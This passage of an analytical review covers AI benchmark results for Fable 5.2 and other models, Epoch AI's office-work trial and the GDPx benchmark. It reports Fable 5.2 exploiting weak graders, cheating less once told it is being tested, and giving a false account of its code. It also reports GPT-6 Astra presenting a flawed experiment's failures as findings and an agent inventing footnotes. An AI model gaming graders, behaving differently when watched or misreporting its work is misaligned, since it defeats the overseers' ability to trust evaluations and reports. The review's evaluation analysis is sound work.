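peralice also gave the model a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 with known flaws in its grading, and raised the target so that the model couldn't reach it easily. Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. It moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and tailored its solution to the test data. Overall, peralice thinks that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that its better behaviour is limited to recognisable honeypots. The work took only a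 couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 10% of the weight in the Intelligence Index, so passing one of its 66 tasks by cheating adds about 0.15 points. To estimate the effect on a whole benchmark, let g be the share of tasks with an exploitable grader, p the share that the model can solve honestly, and e the chance that it cheats successfully on an exploitable task it can't solve. If the flawed tasks are about as hard as the rest, then

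inflation = g × (1 − p) × e

Suppose 10% of the tasks are exploitable, the model can solve 70% honestly, and it cheats on 34% of the others when it gets the chance. Cheating would then inflate its score by 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.34, or about one percentage point. The 34% comes from one of peralice's honeypots, and the other two figures are invented. The inflation would be larger on a badly built benchmark, but cheating is unlikely to explain a gain as large as Fable 5.2's 22 points over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science. It could well account for a lead of one or two points.

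The comparison with Opus 5.5 is probably the least affected, if peralice is right that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. FrontierCode's blocking criteria should also make it fairly resistant to such exploits.

### Recognising a test

The 34% comes from a second experiment, which peralice ran to see whether Fable 5.2 behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. The researcher added one line to the start of a honeypot's instructions, saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

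Anthropic found signs of the same tendency in the model's internal states. In its automated behaviour audit, an investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

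cheema's complaint is that Anthropic reports how often this happens but gives little or no estimate of what it changes. A model that notices a test might behave better than usual, or more cautiously, or might just mention its suspicion and carry on much as before. Knowing only that the figure is 43%, a reader can't tell how far to discount the results of a safety test.

Recognition is less of a problem for the scores in the launch table than it first appears. Fable 5.2 cheated less when peralice told it about the benchmark, so recognition might lower its score on a test with a weak grader. A model could also try harder during a test than at work, which would inflate its score, but neither experiment measured effort. The added line mentioned a benchmark of behaviour, so a model that only recognises a coding problem as an exam question may not react in the same way.

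The larger risk is to claims about honesty and safety, including the 10% cheating rate in the honeypots. If Fable 5.2 can recognise an obvious trap without being told, its behaviour there is a poor guide to what it will do with a customer's code, where shortcuts aren't labelled.

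## Outside trials on professional tasks

In November 2026, two outside groups tested Fable 5.2 on professional work. Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2, tasks from its own office, and no model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, tested Fable 5.2 on GDPx, a new benchmark of specialist work. It came second with 16.4%, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 19.3%.

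### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch's trial of six models also included GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the GPT-6 Astra in the launch table. According to Hong, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but both fell short of the employee standard.

An October round with older models shows what that standard involves. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

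Epoch graded the models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the score is the share of those requirements the work meets, and that 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The October leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A newer model could score much higher and still fall short of 100%, so Fable 5.2 may have been better than Fable 5.1 despite the November verdict.

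Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. They also warn against taking 65% to mean that the models are two thirds of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

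In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model that gets 80% of questions right when it has room to finish would appear to get only 62% right if the limit cut off a random 22% of its runs. Such an error can make the whole experiment worthless, even though it may fail only a few of a rubric's requirements.

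In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a graph cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer with the same task drew a clean, simple chart. The leading models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Anthropic found a similar weakness in Mythos 5.2 when expert teams used it to plan biology projects, so the weakness probably remains, at least partly, in the new model.

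Epoch removed one task from the trial because the models had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do. If Epoch keeps removing tasks, scores from different rounds won't be directly comparable.

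The trial grew out of a smaller experiment by the Epoch researcher Anson Ho, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). In February, Ho gave AI agents three of his own tasks and judged whether he would use the results. All three attempts failed, often in crude ways:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its predictions were far from the original's, and some features were missing.
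- Opus 4.5 wrote an article without graphs and left out some of the survey questions it was supposed to cover. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Ho still preferred to start again.
- ChatGPT Atlas, an AI web browser, copied the main text of an article to a newsletter site but made up the footnotes.

The faults Epoch described in October were subtler, at least for the leading models. An invented footnote is easy to spot, but finding the fault in GPT-6 Astra's experiment requires checking how it ran the tests. Work from better models may therefore need fewer corrections, though reviewers may need more expertise to find the faults.

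Ho gave each of the three February tasks a 5% or 10% chance of success by the end of 2026, and expected the odds to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029. The November verdict is consistent with these forecasts, although the later trials used a different set of tasks.

### How the leaders of an index can fail the trial

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October. But the index has no score that marks the ability to do a job, so the two best models can both be below an employer's standard.

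The index also depends on different kinds of tasks. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks favour clean tasks with a definite end, because developers want to run them quickly and mark them automatically. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for the tests. Both would let a model's benchmark scores rise faster than its usefulness in an office.

Epoch points out that GPT-5.2 matched human experts on OpenAI's GDPval, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Those effects could have been small even if GDPval measured the model's ability perfectly, because businesses take time to adopt any new tool. The faults that Epoch found in finished work are better evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and ability.

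Another reason is that an employer usually needs all the important requirements met at once. Suppose a report has 15 requirements, and a model meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it meets them all is

p^15

At p = 0.90, that is about 21%, and at p = 0.97, about 63%, so a seven-point gain on the rubric would triple the share of reports that need no correction. Failures tend to occur together, so the real shares would be higher than the formula gives. Even so, scores can rise for a long time while almost every piece of work still needs repairs, and then the number of usable pieces can grow quickly.

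A rejected draft may still be useful, and a model can save Ho time even if he discards every faulty draft. His third task, moving an article to the newsletter site and Epoch's own website, takes him about two hours. If checking a draft took 30 minutes, the model would save him time on average if it succeeded more than a quarter of the time. If checking took two hours, delegating the task would never save him time. Epoch's standard is right for work that nobody will check, but too strict for deciding whether to use a model as an assistant.

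### GDPx

GDPx has 206 tasks that SemiAnalysis made with 14 specialised data companies. The tasks cover chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). SemiAnalysis deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate.

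The tasks are very hard. When GDPx came out on November 1, Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 12%. Kan and colleagues report the scores below from late November. The last column converts each score to an equivalent number of tasks with full marks, assuming every task counts equally.

| Rank | Model | Score | Equivalent number of tasks, out of 206 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% | 40 |
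| 2 | Fable 5.2 | 16.4% | 34 |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 4 Neon | 10.1% | 21 |

The models in third and fourth place also came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Kan and colleagues conclude that Astra and Fable are "decisively above all other models" in raw intelligence. The scores support this better for Astra than for Fable. If each model made one pass-or-fail attempt at each task, Astra's 8.4-point lead over Carbon would be about 2.4 standard errors, and Fable's 5.5-point lead about 1.6. Fable's lead over Opus 5.5's launch score would be 1.3 standard errors. The true errors are probably somewhat smaller, because all the models faced the same tasks. Even so, Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable could easily be due to chance.

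The difficulty leaves plenty of room for future models to improve, but many tasks contribute little to the current ranking. Fable and Astra together earned the equivalent of about 74 full marks, so on at least 130 of the 206 tasks, neither earned full marks. The order of the top two depends on the other tasks and on any partial credit.

Safeguards also affected the scores. They sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so SemiAnalysis published a second ranking without those three fields. That ranking gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main one gives all or nothing. Kan and colleagues think either ranking is defensible, since the main one reflects what subscribers get and the second is closer to a measure of ability.

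Even so, the safeguards can't account for most of the marks Fable 5.2 lost. If it had scored zero in all three affected fields and every field had equal weight, its average in the other eight would still have been only 22.6%. The safeguards can affect rankings in a single field much more. Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, probably because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refused more of the tasks.

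SemiAnalysis calls Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". It plotted each model's score against its cost and looked for models that scored higher than every cheaper model. Nearly all of these were OpenAI models, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at the cheapest end. Only GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.2 on the main ranking, so if the plot used the same scores, Astra cost no more than Fable, and a buyer would have had no reason to choose Fable based on GDPx as a whole. Fable 5.2 was expensive on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index too, but it had the highest score there.

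SemiAnalysis rates Astra as bad at software engineering, despite its first place overall. GDPx averages about 19 tasks in each of its 11 fields. If tasks are graded pass or fail and two models score near 20%, the standard error of the difference between them in a single field would be about 13 points, so only a very large gap would be convincing.

Earlier evidence on this point is mixed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the previous Astra scored 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, against 167 for Fable 5.1. Astra scored higher than Fable in mathematics, with 170, and overall, by 166 to 164. But in the launch table, the same Astra beat Fable 5.1 on both coding tests, so its apparent weakness at programming seems to depend on the choice of test.

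SemiAnalysis benefits commercially when people discuss its benchmark, and some of its clients may have a stake in the ranking. However, it has corrected itself on at least one company, and now says it was wrong to predict earlier in the year that Google's Gemini models would decline. The firms that supplied the tasks may also sell training material to AI developers, as many data companies do. A model trained on similar tasks from the same supplier would have an advantage even if the test itself was not in its training data.

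### What individual reviewers found

Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder to a person. According to Mowshowitz, Mollick began by asking for the most impressive feat the model could manage. His later requests were to hack a piece of hardware, set up a business that makes money, recreate history's hardest humanities course and carry out original academic research. Mowshowitz considers the research interesting and useful.

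Mollick's requests covered far more kinds of work than a typical benchmark, but they left the model a lot of freedom. A model that can choose which business to start or which question to research can avoid work it does badly. An employee often has to do a particular task to someone else's specification, as the models did at Epoch. Mollick's favourable view and Epoch's verdict are therefore compatible.

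Mowshowitz still uses Opus 5.5 for most things and recommends Fable 5.2 for long, complex or difficult tasks, including those for which he would previously have considered Astra. He thinks people who don't use enough tokens to worry about the cost are better off with a simple default than carefully choosing a model and effort setting for every task.

His advice fits the benchmark results, which show large gains on some technical work and little difference between Fable and Opus on business documents. But the advice isn't fully independent evidence, because he discusses the launch scores in the same review and they may have influenced him.

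Kan and colleagues are more sceptical of users' impressions. In late November, many people on social media were praising Gemini 4 Neon and criticising GPT-6.2 Astra, although GPT-6.2 Astra ranked higher on GDPx. SemiAnalysis thinks that most of these people don't work on problems hard enough to show the difference between the models, so their opinions mainly reflect how pleasant a model is to use. It finds OpenAI's newest models very unpleasant, and blames heavy reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) combined with poor example data.

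This explanation is plausible, especially since Mowshowitz also sees little difference between strong models on everyday work. But people could use it to dismiss any user who disagrees with the benchmark. Pleasantness also has practical value for someone who works with a model all day, because a model that is tiresome to direct can take up the time it was supposed to save.

### Few tasks, one employer and visible authorship

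Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, cites audits that found frequent flaws in widely used agent benchmarks, including incomplete checking programs, test software that models can exploit, leaked answers and missing statistical tests. He recommends tasks that have real business value, are specified by experts and are at the limit of what current models can do, and reporting that shows where a model fails instead of giving only an average.

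Epoch's trial meets most of these criteria. Its tasks come from people who do the work, and its description of the failed experiment is more useful to a research manager than another percentage. A person who reads the finished work can also notice faults that a checking program wasn't written to detect. Human graders can still be deceived, though, as peralice was at first by Fable 5.2's false account of its own code.

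The trial's greatest statistical weakness is its size. If the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, which is a guess, the standard error of the average gap over 11 tasks is

25 / √11 ≈ 7.5 points

Two models would then need to be about 15 points apart for their order to be reasonably certain. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in October, but either could still be considerably better than the other. It is much safer to conclude that neither could replace an employee, since both were 35 points below the standard.

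That standard is also specific to Epoch. A small business that needs a readable chart might accept one that Epoch's designers would reject for its style, while a bank that needs a record of who approved every figure might reject a report that Epoch would publish. Epoch's tasks also include little of the daily work in many other jobs, such as negotiating with customers or supervising staff. GDPx covers more professions, but it can't test a company's own rules and habits either.

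Graders who know that a model did the work may mark it differently. They might look harder for mistakes, or forgive faults because the work is impressive for a machine. Some may also have a personal interest in the outcome, since the trial tests whether AI can do their jobs. Removing the model's name would help, but graders may still recognise their colleagues' styles and guess that unfamiliar work came from a model.

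Steunebrink recommends testing a benchmark's grading with control submissions. Epoch could do this by mixing in work from newly hired employees who had the same background information as the model, one attempt and no help. Their scores would also show how hard the standard is for people to meet. Ho says he normally gets many helpful comments on his own articles, so a good employee's first draft might not score 100% either. If new employees averaged 90%, a model that scored 85% would be nearly ready for the same supervised role, even though Epoch would still count its work as a failure.
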